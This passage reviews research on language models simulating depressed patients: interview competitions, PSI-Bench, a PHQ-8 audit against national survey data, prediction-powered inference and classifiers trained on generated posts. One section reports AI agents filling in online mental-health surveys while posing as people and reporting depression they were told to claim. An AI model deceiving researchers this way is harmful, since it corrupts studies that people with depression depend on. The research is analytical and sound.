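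The main measure was closeness, calculated as (63 − |actual score − estimated score|) / 63 and averaged over the personas. The best run, by a team from the University of Jaén, reached 0.93, an average error of about 4.4 points. The team's interviews averaged only six or seven messages. According to *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), the interviewer in the team's best run was empathic but disclosed nothing about itself.

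A closeness of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the formula gives high scores even to crude guesses. A team that guessed 18 for every persona, without asking any questions, would have scored 0.83. Only six of the thirteen runs did better, and five did worse. Symptoms were even harder to identify. The best runs found 29% of the personas' main symptoms, while picking four of the 21 symptoms at random would find 19% on average. The programs often estimated how depressed a persona was supposed to be, but they usually missed its main symptoms, which a researcher studying how people experience depression would need to know.

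The choice of interviewer also made a large difference. Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025), in *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*, gave four models the same instructions and had each interview all twelve personas. GPT-4o's estimates averaged about 11, those of two Gemini models about 22, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 28. The true average was 20. Claude wrote the longest messages, and the personas' replies to it averaged 222 words, compared with 137 for GPT-4o. Simulated interviews therefore partly reflect the interviewer's habits.

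### Interviewing the same persona twice

ChatGPT was a poor platform for checking whether a persona gives stable answers, because OpenAI kept changing it. It sometimes offered two very different replies and asked Miyaguchi and colleagues to pick one. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fine-tuned twenty personas on the histories of different users, according to CLEF's *eRisk* task description. All were based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The organisers released them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anyone could interview exactly the same persona again.

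The answers still varied. Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, report that early versions of their system gave substantially different totals when they repeated an interview. Their interviewer was also a language model, which caused some of the variation, but not all of it. When they asked Persona 3 whether it had been harder on itself than usual, it denied this in one session, but in a different session it said that it definitely had been.

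Real people also contradict themselves, especially from one week to the next, but these two answers supposedly came from the same person at the same point in life, and self-criticism is one of the symptoms that teams had to score. Gong and Guecha responded by running 10 to 30 interviews per persona and submitting the three closest to the consensus. They came second of 21 teams, with a closeness of 0.91. Repeating interviews makes sense in a competition, but a clinic can't interview a patient twenty times from a fresh start. In a research dataset, this instability could be mistaken for differences between people, because twenty interviews with Persona 3 would contain a range of answers about self-criticism even though they all simulate one person.

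Repeating an assessment can't remove an error that recurs every time. Persona 20 had an official score of 6 (minimal depression), but the team's two systems rated it at 28 and 20. Gong and Guecha attribute the gap to the difficulty of getting candid answers from evasive personas. It is also possible that the systems shared the same scoring mistakes, since both used GPT-5-nano for scoring, or that Persona 20 sounds more depressed than its official score indicates. Clinicians could settle this by interviewing the persona.

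### What a correct diagnosis proves

In the 2025 task, the prompt included each simulated patient's score and main symptoms. TalkDep had also kept only the sample dialogues from which a language model could recover the score, which favours personas whose scores language models can easily estimate. A correct estimate therefore shows that one model can detect what another was instructed to express. This is a useful check on the software but weak evidence about people, whose symptoms were not designed to be easy to detect.

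It isn't clear how closely the personas relate to real people. Parapar and colleagues say the personas are based on users' histories, which three clinicians examined to agree on the scores. Wang and colleagues state that they used no real patient data. Both can be true if the users were not patients, but then the official scores come from clinicians reading online text, not from completed questionnaires.

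*The Average Patient* (2026) shows that simulated patients can hide a program's weaknesses. In one condition, seven models played patients whose prompts gave only a severity, such as "moderately depressed". An interviewing program asked about each symptom, and a second model scored the transcript. Leaving aside suicidal thoughts, these patients lacked at most 0.3% of the symptoms on the questionnaire, so a program that ticked every symptom without using the conversation would have done just as well.

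In another condition, each simulated patient's prompt contained a real survey respondent's answers. The program matched 96–98% of the answers on whether a symptom was present. Marking every symptom as present would have matched 81%, because 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The program also placed 42–61% of these patients in the right severity band, up from 20–26% in the first condition. The program was the same in both conditions, so its apparent accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had made the patients.

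Real patients can also be reluctant to talk. *PatientAct* (2026) describes a persistent finding that simulated patients disclose too readily and resolve their core problems within a single session. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that many become compliant after a few turns, which creates false signs of progress. The eRisk personas were more demanding because their instructions forbade them to diagnose themselves. But the competition did not test the same programs on people with known BDI-II scores, which is the only way to show whether the winning programs would work in a clinic.

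### Comparing simulated patients with human conversations

*PSI-Bench*, released in April 2026, examines whether simulated conversations, taken together, resemble human ones. It tests seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, in two simulation frameworks. Patient-Ψ gives the model a structured account of the patient's beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviour. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into rules, which the model uses to check and revise its replies. Each simulated patient received a profile extracted from one of 1,398 human conversations, then talked for up to 16 turns with a model playing the counsellor.

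The benchmark has five measures: the patient's stage in working through a problem, emotional tone, variety of vocabulary, length, and words associated with depression. To measure stage, a model sorts messages other than small talk into "problem" (stuck in distress), "transition" (starting to reflect) and "change" (a new understanding or a plan). At each turn, the benchmark calculates the share of messages in each stage for human and simulated patients. It compares the two sets of shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their average distance from the midpoint between them. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and largest if the groups have no stage in common. The benchmark averages it over the turns and treats emotional tone in the same way.

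The length score is simpler. If *c*_sim and *c*_human are the average numbers of words, the score is

100 · exp(−|log(*c*_sim / *c*_human)|)

Suppose simulated patients write 60 words per message and people write 20. The ratio is 3, and the exponential of −log 3 is 1/3, so the score is 33. The score would be the same if the lengths were swapped, because the formula amounts to dividing the smaller number by the larger. The benchmark calculates one score for message length and one for sentence length, then averages them.

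The real gaps were mostly wider than in that example:

| | People | Simulated patients, range over 14 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Variety of vocabulary, average | 66 | 58 to 118 |
| Variety of vocabulary, spread between patients | 24 | 7 to 10 |
| Messages with a depression-related word or hesitation | 34% | 50% to 93% |

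Variety of vocabulary is measured here by how many words a speaker typically uses before repetition reaches a set level. Most simulated patients used too varied a vocabulary, and in all 14 settings the patients differed too little from each other. The top-ranked setting, Llama 3.1 8B with Patient-Ψ, came fairly close to the human average, at 58, but its patients differed from each other less than a third as much as people did. Some of the human spread is probably noise, because people wrote much less than the simulated patients and the measure is less stable for short texts. The human data also mix several kinds of conversation, which would add to the spread.

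Simulated patients also recovered too fast. They moved out of the "problem" stage by about turn 3, whereas over 40% of human messages were still in it throughout the first 16 turns. Their tone shifted from negative to positive over about the same period, which resembles the softened distress in generated posts. At any given turn, 30–50% of people showed no clear emotion, while simulated patients almost always showed one.

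Part of this speed may come from the length of the messages. Llama 3.3 70B with Patient-Ψ wrote 144 words per message, so by turn 3 its patients had said as much as a person says in about 24 messages. Comparing the stages after equal numbers of words would show how much of the difference remains.

*PSI-Bench* concludes that the framework may matter more than the model, but its scores don't clearly support this. Switching frameworks changed a model's overall score by at most 13 points out of 100, while switching models changed the score by up to 15 points in Patient-Ψ and 22 in Roleplay-doh. The finding that larger models are not reliably better has firmer support, since gpt-oss-20b scored higher than gpt-oss-120b in both frameworks. None of the seven models tested was a leading model of 2026.

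### Agreement with professionals

To check the ranking, the researchers recruited 20 people working in mental health or related care, including psychologists, counsellors and social workers. The recruits compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one closer to how a real patient would talk. Their majority choice agreed with the benchmark 92% of the time (kappa 0.82). Individual professionals agreed with each other much less (kappa 0.43).

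The test was fairly easy because the two settings in each pair were at least four ranks apart and the professionals first read the human conversation behind the profile. After reading its short, hesitant messages, they could have agreed with the benchmark most of the time just by picking the shorter simulation. They also saw only the first three patient messages, so their choices can't confirm the findings about progress over 16 turns.

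The human data are a more serious weakness. Of the 1,398 conversations, 923 are chats between crowdworkers, one seeking help and the other offering it. The rest are transcripts of counselling and motivational interviewing. The researchers acknowledge that the material is crowd-sourced or acted and includes no recordings of real therapy. Mental-health education has long relied on actors, as they point out, but that doesn't make crowdworkers a sample of people with depression. A simulated patient that matched the crowdworkers perfectly might still be unlike a patient in a clinic.

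Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, found a similar difference in German. Students played the client in 64 sessions, and an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, did so in another 74. The students used 59% of their sentences to describe and clarify problems and 11% to seek solutions, compared with 45% and 18% for the model. Taken together, the two studies suggest that simulated patients probably move to solutions faster than people who are acting. Neither study compared simulated patients with people who are ill.

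### What experts and distributions each detect

An expert can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. The professionals in the *PSI-Bench* study complained of simulated patients who were too polished and whose distress resembled a "coherent story". Distribution measures can miss even answers that make no sense. A program that answered every question with a message from the same turn of a randomly chosen human conversation would match the human data almost perfectly on length, stage and emotional tone. A clinician would reject it within a minute because its answers would have nothing to do with the questions.

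Experts who judge one patient at a time can't tell whether the patients are too alike as a group. *The Average Patient* reused the twelve TalkDep personas, but without their sample dialogues and with other models playing them. Among the personas labelled moderate or severe, 81–100% of the interviews showed all eight depressive symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, whereas 45–80% of real survey respondents with the same total scores reported all eight. Interviews with different TalkDep personas also varied 1.6 to 2.2 times less than interviews based on real people's answers. As with generated posts, each patient is believable alone, since many people do have all eight symptoms. But the group includes too few patients who sleep well but feel worthless, or who have lost their appetite but can still concentrate.

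Putting real survey answers in the prompt restored half to two thirds of the variation in those answers. This is the most promising fix so far, and it also worked with artificial answers drawn from a statistical model of the survey. Both versions require people to have completed the survey first.

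## Simulated questionnaire answers against national survey data

Questionnaire answers are relevant to the question about text because researchers can check them against national data, which they can't do with generated posts. For years, the US government has asked representative samples of adults the same eight questions about depression. If a language model answers those questions for a long list of invented Americans, anyone can compare its answers with the real ones. Researchers have no such figures for posts, since nobody knows, for example, what share of all Americans with depression would name money as their main stressor.

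*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, by the independent researcher Patrick Keough, compares simulated questionnaire answers with national survey data. Almost every simulated person with a high score had a combination of symptoms that fits a basic diagnostic rule, but the simulated population was much more depressed than the real one.

### Scoring the PHQ-8

The PHQ-8 measures how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of eight problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, and unusual slowness or restlessness. Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Totals of 0–4 count as minimal, 5–9 as mild, 10–14 as moderate, 15–19 as moderately severe and 20–24 as severe. The usual threshold for considering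 treatment is 10. The longer PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which Keough left out because the models might have refused to answer it.

A person can have a high total without being depressed. Someone with a newborn, for example, could reach 10 by scoring 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration. A diagnosis under DSM-5 requires low mood or loss of interest, so Keough checked whether each simulated person with a total of 10 or more scored at least 2 on one of those two questions.

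### 28,800 sets of answers

In December 2025 and January 2026, Keough ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, all cheap enough to use in bulk. Combining five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses gave 120 profiles. Each model answered 30 times per profile in each of two framings. One listed the facts as on a clinic's intake form, and the other put them in the first person ("I am single"). Scores averaged 0.32 points higher with the intake form, a small difference.

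The models were instructed to give the statistically likely answers for that group in the US population, as whole numbers only. The instructions gave the questionnaire's name but not its questions, so the models had to have learned the questions in training. No profile mentioned depression, so the natural comparison is with American adults in general. The real scores came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 2005 to 2018, weighted to represent the country. Half of the simulated people were transgender, far more than in the population, so the main comparison uses only the other half.

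| Group | Average, US adults | Average, simulated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The simulated scores were too high in every group, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. They reached the treatment threshold in 18.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% among American adults. The simulated rate ranged from 9.4% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike the real population, the profiles represented every income level equally, but this can't explain the excess because scores were also too high within each income level.

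The simulated scores also clustered in a higher range than real ones. About 77% of real adults score between 0 and 4, whereas 55% of the simulated scores fell between 5 and 9. About one real adult in 170 scores 20 or more, but none of the 14,400 simulated sets of answers in the main comparison did. A sample built from these answers would therefore include too many people with moderate symptoms and nobody with severe symptoms.

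Both errors probably arose because the models avoided the ends of the scale. They chose "not at all" for 34% of the questions, compared with 75% for real adults, and "nearly every day" for 0.9%, compared with 3.9%. Avoiding the extremes would make well people look ill and severely ill people look less ill. This may be why the scores err in the opposite direction from generated posts, in which depressed personas sounded too cheerful. Because these profiles included no diagnosis, the audit can confirm only the effect on well people.

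*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a different error, a tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. This would normally lower the score on a depression questionnaire, so it is unlikely to explain the excess.

The prompt may explain some of the overall 4-point excess. The models were asked for a "Standardized Patient", and patients are more depressed than the general public. Keough estimated that people attending primary care average between 4.6 and 5.6, which would leave 1.4 to 2.4 points unexplained. One American internet panel averaged 6.4, close to the simulated average of 7.0. Such panels tend to report more symptoms than representative samples. The models may have learned more from research on these panels than from national surveys, but the audit didn't test this.

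### What the diagnostic rule can detect

Across all 120 profiles, 97.3% of the 9,590 sets of answers that totaled 10 or more satisfied the rule about low mood or loss of interest. The rule is easy to satisfy, because 89.6% still passed when Keough kept the totals fixed and drew the individual answers at random from those each model usually gave. GLM-4.7's actual answers passed no more often than answers drawn this way. No clinician reviewed the answers, so the 97.3% is weaker evidence of realism than the ratings by psychologists who interviewed simulated patients. But a reviewer who checked every case against the rule would find almost nothing wrong with a dataset in which depression was 2.4 times too common.

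### Differences by income, race and gender

In the national data, low-income adults score 2.02 points higher than high-income adults. The simulated gap was 4.75 points, 2.4 times as large. However, the low-income profiles also listed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and adults on Medicaid are more depressed than others with similar incomes. Compared with real low-income adults on Medicaid, the simulated low-income scores are too high by 4.21 points instead of 5.48. The real gap also rises to 3.29 points, which makes the simulated gap only 1.4 times as large.

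The racial differences are smaller:

| Difference from white adults | US adults | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian | −0.76 | −1.07 |

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, gave Black people lower scores than white people, whereas Black people scored higher in the national survey. The other two models also gave Black people higher scores, but the gap was about a third smaller than in the survey. Keough concludes that the simulation does not reproduce the disparities for Black and Hispanic adults, and warns that anyone auditing such data for fairness would wrongly find no racial gap.

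The simulated Black and white people had the same incomes, genders and relationship statuses, while the national figures compare all Black adults with all white adults, whose incomes differ. Suppose the share of people on low incomes were 16 percentage points higher among Black adults than among white adults, and the share on high incomes 16 percentage points lower. Since average scores at those two income levels differ by 2.02 points, income alone would produce a racial gap of about 0.32 points. A model that gave the same scores to Black and white people with equal incomes could therefore be right. NHANES records income, so comparing real people at the same income level could show whether it is. Until someone does this, the lack of a racial gap in the simulated scores is weak evidence that the models are biased, although a researcher who used these balanced profiles to estimate national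 disparities would still get the wrong answer.

No such check is possible for transgender people, because no released national dataset includes both a PHQ-8 score and gender identity. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1 and transgender men 9.9, about 3 points above the corresponding cisgender groups. The gap ranged from 0.8 points for GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody can say which model is closest. Researchers may be most tempted to use generated data for groups like this, where human data are missing, but without human data they can't check its accuracy.

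### Which symptoms go together

Keough also calculated the correlations between the eight symptoms (28 pairs) and compared them between groups using the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two tables of correlations. After matching for severity, the distance was 0.80 between low- and high-income groups, 0.41 to 0.54 between transgender and cisgender groups, and 0.17 to 0.21 between white people and other racial groups. All of these distances were larger than chance would usually produce. Since each pair appears twice in the table, a distance of 0.80 means that a typical correlation differed by about 0.11, and a distance of 0.20 means a difference of about 0.03. The racial differences are tiny, and even the largest difference, between income groups, is modest.

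These distances compare simulated groups with each other. The correlations may also differ between real groups, which the audit did not measure. Testing whether a single factor, general depression, can account for the correlations gives better evidence of an error. Researchers often accept a mismatch of up to 0.08 on this test. The average was 0.04 for real adults and between 0.09 and 0.13 for the simulated groups. The mismatch also depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, nine of the twelve groups met the 0.08 standard under the simpler of two methods, while none did with the other two models.

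### When a second draw changes the score

When Keough ran the same prompt twice, the two scores fell into different severity bands 35% of the time with the intake form and 32% of the time with the first-person description. About one pair in five fell on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. This would be a serious problem in a clinic that recorded one answer as a patient's result.

In a generated dataset, however, each draw stands for a different person, and people who share a race, gender and income don't all have the same symptoms. The national figures imply that two adults chosen at random would fall into different bands about 38% of the time. So changes between draws are not in themselves a fault, and some models may vary too little. The standard deviation was 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3.9 for American adults.

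Lowering the temperature to 0, the usual way to make a model more consistent, would make a simulated population worse. In a smaller test with twelve profiles, GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 gave the same total score on all 30 draws for more than half of the profiles.

Keough makes no claim about whether the models produce the right amount of variation, because each prompt described one fixed profile and asked for likely answers. Testing this would require prompts that ask for many different people from the same group.

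### How far the results extend

The main baseline ends in 2018, and Americans have since reported more depression, with their average score rising from 2.98 to 3.97 in the 2021–2023 survey. Against these newer data, the excess shrinks by 0.9 to 1.3 points in every group but never disappears. The smallest excess falls from 2.75 to 1.83. Part of the rise in reported depression may come from people now entering their answers privately instead of giving them to an interviewer, since they may admit to more symptoms that way. Keough keeps the older surveys as the main baseline because they contain far more data, but the newer survey may be the fairer comparison because language models are also questioned without an interviewer.

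All four models were among the cheaper ones available. Keough reran twelve of the profiles in August 2026 and found averages within half a point of the originals, but used the same models or close substitutes. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but no study discussed here has tested them this way.

The models also returned only numbers, so the audit can't show whether posts they wrote would be stereotyped or would describe low mood well. The audit is most relevant to generated text when a researcher wants to count something across many simulated people.

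### Can recalibration fix the scores?

Adjusting the averages works better than Keough's conclusion suggests. Keough argues that no correction can remove the bias, but concedes that a user "can still correct the level". The simplest correction, subtracting 4 points from every score, makes the overall average right but leaves low-income people about 1.5 points too high and high-income people about 1.3 too low. Separate adjustments for income, race and gender would do better. Keough found that adjustments of this kind still miss some combined groups, such as high-income transgender women, by about 0.4 points, which is a tenth of the original error.

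Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the correlations unchanged and can't create the missing severe cases. A researcher could instead replace each simulated total with the real total at the same rank, so that the top 0.6% of simulated people scored 20 or more. This would give the totals the right distribution but wouldn't determine which symptoms each person had. The statistical model that Kumagae and Kaneko used on survey answers also reproduced which answers tend to occur together.

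Recalibration can therefore fix more than Keough allows, but only by taking the correct values from human data. Once a national survey has supplied the averages, the distribution and the correlations, the language model adds little. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that generated answers might help researchers identify badly worded questions early on, but can't replace human samples for estimating severity, prevalence or the accuracy of a threshold.

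### Prediction-powered inference

A method called prediction-powered inference combines many generated answers with a smaller number of human ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain it for averages:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) in a random sample

Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, and a researcher knows everyone's age, gender and income but not their PHQ-8 score. A language model predicts a score for each person, and the predictions average 7.0. A random sample of 500 people then fill in the questionnaire. Their scores average 3.1, while the model's predictions for them average 7.2. The predictions for the sample are 4.1 points too high on average, so the estimate for the city is 7.0 − 4.1 = 2.9.

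The model's general tendency to predict high scores cancels out. If every prediction were 3 points higher, the calculation would be 10.0 − 7.1, which is still 2.9. The adjustment comes from the difference between the model's predictions for the sample (7.2) and for the whole city (7.0). The higher figure for the sample suggests that it happened to include somewhat too many people from groups with more depression, so the method lowers the human average from 3.1 to 2.9.

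Without the 500 people, the researcher would have only the predicted average of 7.0, and predictions for another million adults wouldn't reveal the error. The sample also has to be random. If the 500 people came from a depression forum and averaged 12, the same calculation would give 7.0 + 4.8 = 11.8 for the city. The Reddit corpora described earlier therefore couldn't be used to correct estimates for a whole population, or even for everyone with depression.

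The method can make the human sample somewhat smaller. If well-scaled predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation between people, then *n* human answers give about as much information as *n* / (1 − *R*²) answers would without predictions. With an *R*² of 0.10, a researcher could interview 450 people and get the precision of 500. Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 and the predictions have one of 2, the correlation between them must be above about 0.26 for the method to help.

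Wei and Zhu tested the method on 46 questions from a 2017 American health survey, using census-style records for 3.2 million people. The best language model for these questions, GPT-5-mini, increased the effective sample size for averages by 2.6%, equivalent to adding 13 people to a sample of 500. A conventional statistical model trained on earlier years of the survey increased it by 12.2%. The gains were smaller for mental health, where even the conventional model typically added only 4% to 6%. They were smaller still for differences between groups, where GPT-5-mini added 0.3% for comparing women with men and 0.7% for comparing white people with everyone else.

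Language models compared better with conventional models when there was little earlier data to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 human answers. It might therefore be more useful for a new question about stressors than for the PHQ-8, which surveys have included for years.

The same formula would work for the share of people who name money as their main stressor, if a random sample answered the question and the model predicted each person's answer. But it corrects one figure at a time and leaves the generated posts unchanged. A researcher would also have to decide how many human answers to collect for each question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy on a question does not necessarily show how much another human answer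 would improve the estimate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines several ways of improving simulated answers and also relies on a small set of human responses for the correction.

### Generated answers in online samples

All these corrections depend on the human answers coming from humans. *The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screening* tested how easily a language model could pass for a patient in an online study. The researchers gave a commercially available model, with no special set-up, 2,106 brief descriptions of people with particular diagnoses and had it complete seven standard questionnaires covering mood, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive, trauma-related, psychotic, neurodegenerative and eating disorders. On five of the seven, simulated people with the matching diagnosis scored above the clinical threshold, and scores rose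 steadily with their assigned severity.

This shows that the model can report the symptoms expected for a diagnosis, but not that its answers would get past software designed to detect automated respondents or be distributed like those of real patients. Screening questionnaires ask about symptoms openly, so a person who wanted to appear depressed could also choose the right answers. But researchers have often treated careful, consistent answers as a sign of good data, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that they can no longer rely on this.

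*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways generated answers can enter a sample. Participants may ask a chatbot to write or polish some answers, perhaps only to improve the English, or they may have an agent read and fill in the whole survey. The paper also describes an indirect effect, in which people change what they write because they expect language models to be involved. In its pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used a model, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

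Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents vary widely. Xu and Malkin, who found signs of chatbot use in many written answers, saw no agents in mid-2025. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from simple scripted bots rather than AI agents.

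Prolific funded that second study and supplied its detection tool, which outside researchers can't check. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the result may not apply to less selective samples. A respondent who fails a test for AI isn't necessarily an agent, so the true share of agents on many platforms probably lies between the two sets of figures.

Written answers may help researchers detect AI agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents with 3,242 people on a survey about AI. The agents were much closer to people in their ratings and behaviour than in what they wrote. The comparison used group averages, so it doesn't show that a researcher could reliably identify a single generated answer. But it suggests that a depression study that used only rating scales would be easier to contaminate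 unnoticed than one that also asked people to describe their troubles.

Even a small number of AI agents could seriously distort a study of depression, because most real people don't qualify for one. Suppose 1,000 respondents complete an online screening, and those who score 10 or more on the PHQ-8 can join a paid study. Fifty of the respondents are agents whose owners have told them to report depression. If all 50 agents and 7.5% of the 950 real people (71) qualify, agents would be 5% of respondents but 41% of the group with apparent depression. Each agent could report a believable set of symptoms, and any findings about the group's stressors would be based partly on text generated by a language model.

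## Training detectors on generated posts and testing them on real ones

Generated text has worked best as training data for classifiers, and testing those classifiers on real posts can reveal flaws in the text. In the strongest recent study, a classifier trained only on generated posts came within 0.03 to 0.09 of the F1 score of one trained on real posts. This is good evidence that generated posts can help detect signs of depression in real ones, but much weaker evidence that they resemble what people with depression write.

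### How the test works

The researcher trains one classifier on generated posts and a second, of the same type, on real posts. Both then classify the same set of real posts, none of which were used in training. The difference between their scores shows how much performance drops when generated posts replace real ones in training. A third classifier, trained on both kinds of post, shows whether adding generated posts to real ones improves performance.

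Researchers call this design train-on-synthetic, test-on-real. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, consider it the most decisive evidence that generated text is useful. Comparing a detector trained on generated posts with one trained on real posts is fair only if both use the same type of classifier, the same test posts and the same scoring. Most of the studies below fail to meet at least one of these conditions, usually in a way that favours the generated text.

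### An early test on suicidal posts

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*. They drew 14 topics linked to suicidal thoughts from the psychology literature, including hopelessness, unemployment, bullying and racism. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Flan-T5-XXL and Llama 2 13B to generate suicidal and non-suicidal texts about each topic. For comparison, they also had the models generate texts without a list of topics. Each dataset had only 395 to 646 texts.

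The researchers used these texts to train two small language models, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and tested them on posts by 172 Reddit users from a University of Maryland dataset. Annotators had rated each user's suicide risk on four levels. For most tests, Ghanadian and colleagues merged the levels into two, counting moderate and high risk as suicidal and the other two as non-suicidal.

ALBERT and DistilBERT both reached an F1 score of 0.82 when trained on a mixture of topic-based texts from all three generators. For training on data from real users, the paper reports 0.87 for ALBERT and 0.75 for DistilBERT. By these scores, training on generated text worked almost as well as training on real data for ALBERT, and better for DistilBERT.

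The list of topics helped most when the generator did badly without it. It raised ALBERT's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.75 with Llama 2's texts. With GPT-3.5's texts, accuracy rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, and F1 stayed at 0.79.

Classifiers trained on generated text performed poorly when they had to tell all four risk levels apart. ALBERT's F1 score was 0.43 after training on GPT-3.5's texts, against 0.87 after training on real users. DistilBERT classified only 6% of users correctly. Assigning every user the rarest level would have got 12% right, so something other than poor text, such as mismatched labels, may explain DistilBERT's result. Ghanadian and colleagues attributed the failure to the vague boundaries between levels and dropped the four-level task.

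### What an F1 score of 0.82 means here

Of the 172 test users, 110 counted as suicidal. A program that labelled every user suicidal would find all 110, for a recall of 1, and would be right 64% of the time, for a precision of 0.64. Its F1 score for the suicidal class would be 2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.78. A detector trained on the generated text scored only slightly higher, at 0.82, and one trained on GPT-3.5's texts alone scored 0.79.

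This comparison depends on whether the F1 score describes one class or averages over both, which the paper doesn't state. ALBERT's accuracy was 0.77. At that accuracy on these users, an average weighted by class size couldn't reach 0.80, so the 0.82 must describe the suicidal class alone. These figures imply that ALBERT correctly flagged about 91 of the 110 suicidal users and wrongly flagged about 21 of the other 62.

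The real-data score of 0.87 can't be the same measure. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 makes 22 or 23 mistakes on 172 users. Even if every mistake were a missed suicidal user, its F1 score for the suicidal class would be at least 0.88. The figure appears to come from *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023), where ALBERT scored 0.869 on the four-level task. The 2024 paper gives nearly the same real-data scores for both tasks.

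Accuracy is easier to compare because merging four levels into two can only remove mistakes. The classifier trained on real users would therefore be right at least 87% of the time on the two-level task, while the one trained on generated text was right 77% of the time, misclassifying at least 17 more of the 172 users. For DistilBERT, accuracy was 76% with generated text and at least 77% with real users, so generated text did at best about as well, despite its apparent advantage.

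### Adding 30% of the real data

Ghanadian and colleagues then added real users' posts to GPT-3.5's topic-based texts, a tenth of the real training set at a time. ALBERT's accuracy rose from 0.71 with no real data to 0.75 with 10%, 0.81 with 20% and 0.83 with 30%. At 30%, its F1 score was 0.88, which they present as matching or beating the result of training on the full real dataset.

The F1 scores suggest parity, but accuracy was still 0.83 against 0.87. That difference is about seven users and could be chance, so rough parity remains plausible. The contribution of the generated text is less clear, because the researchers did not train a classifier on only the real users, who number about 168, or thirty per cent of the training set. If that classifier had also reached 0.83, the generated text would have added nothing to accuracy.

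The classifier with 30% real data seems to have caught nearly all the suicidal users but wrongly flagged about 25 of the 62 others. One possible reason is that all four non-suicidal sample texts printed in the paper are stories of recovery, in which the narrator finds a job, a support group or a good couples therapist. A classifier trained on such texts could learn to treat hope as the sign that someone is at low risk of suicide. It would then wrongly flag real people who are miserable but not suicidal.

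### Topics inside the classifier

A classifier's score doesn't show whether it learned anything about the 14 topics. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) looked inside two versions of ALBERT, one trained on the real users and one on the mixture of real and generated text. A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses each list as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 4,096. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

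For each topic, they averaged the features separately over posts about that topic and over unrelated Reddit posts. They then measured the cosine distance between the two averages, which is 0 when the averages point in the same direction. A larger distance means the classifier represents the topic more distinctly.

| Topic | Trained on real users | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
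| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance grew for 11 of the 13 topics in the full results. The classifier trained on real users hardly separated racism and immigration from ordinary Reddit posts, but both topics became much more distinct.

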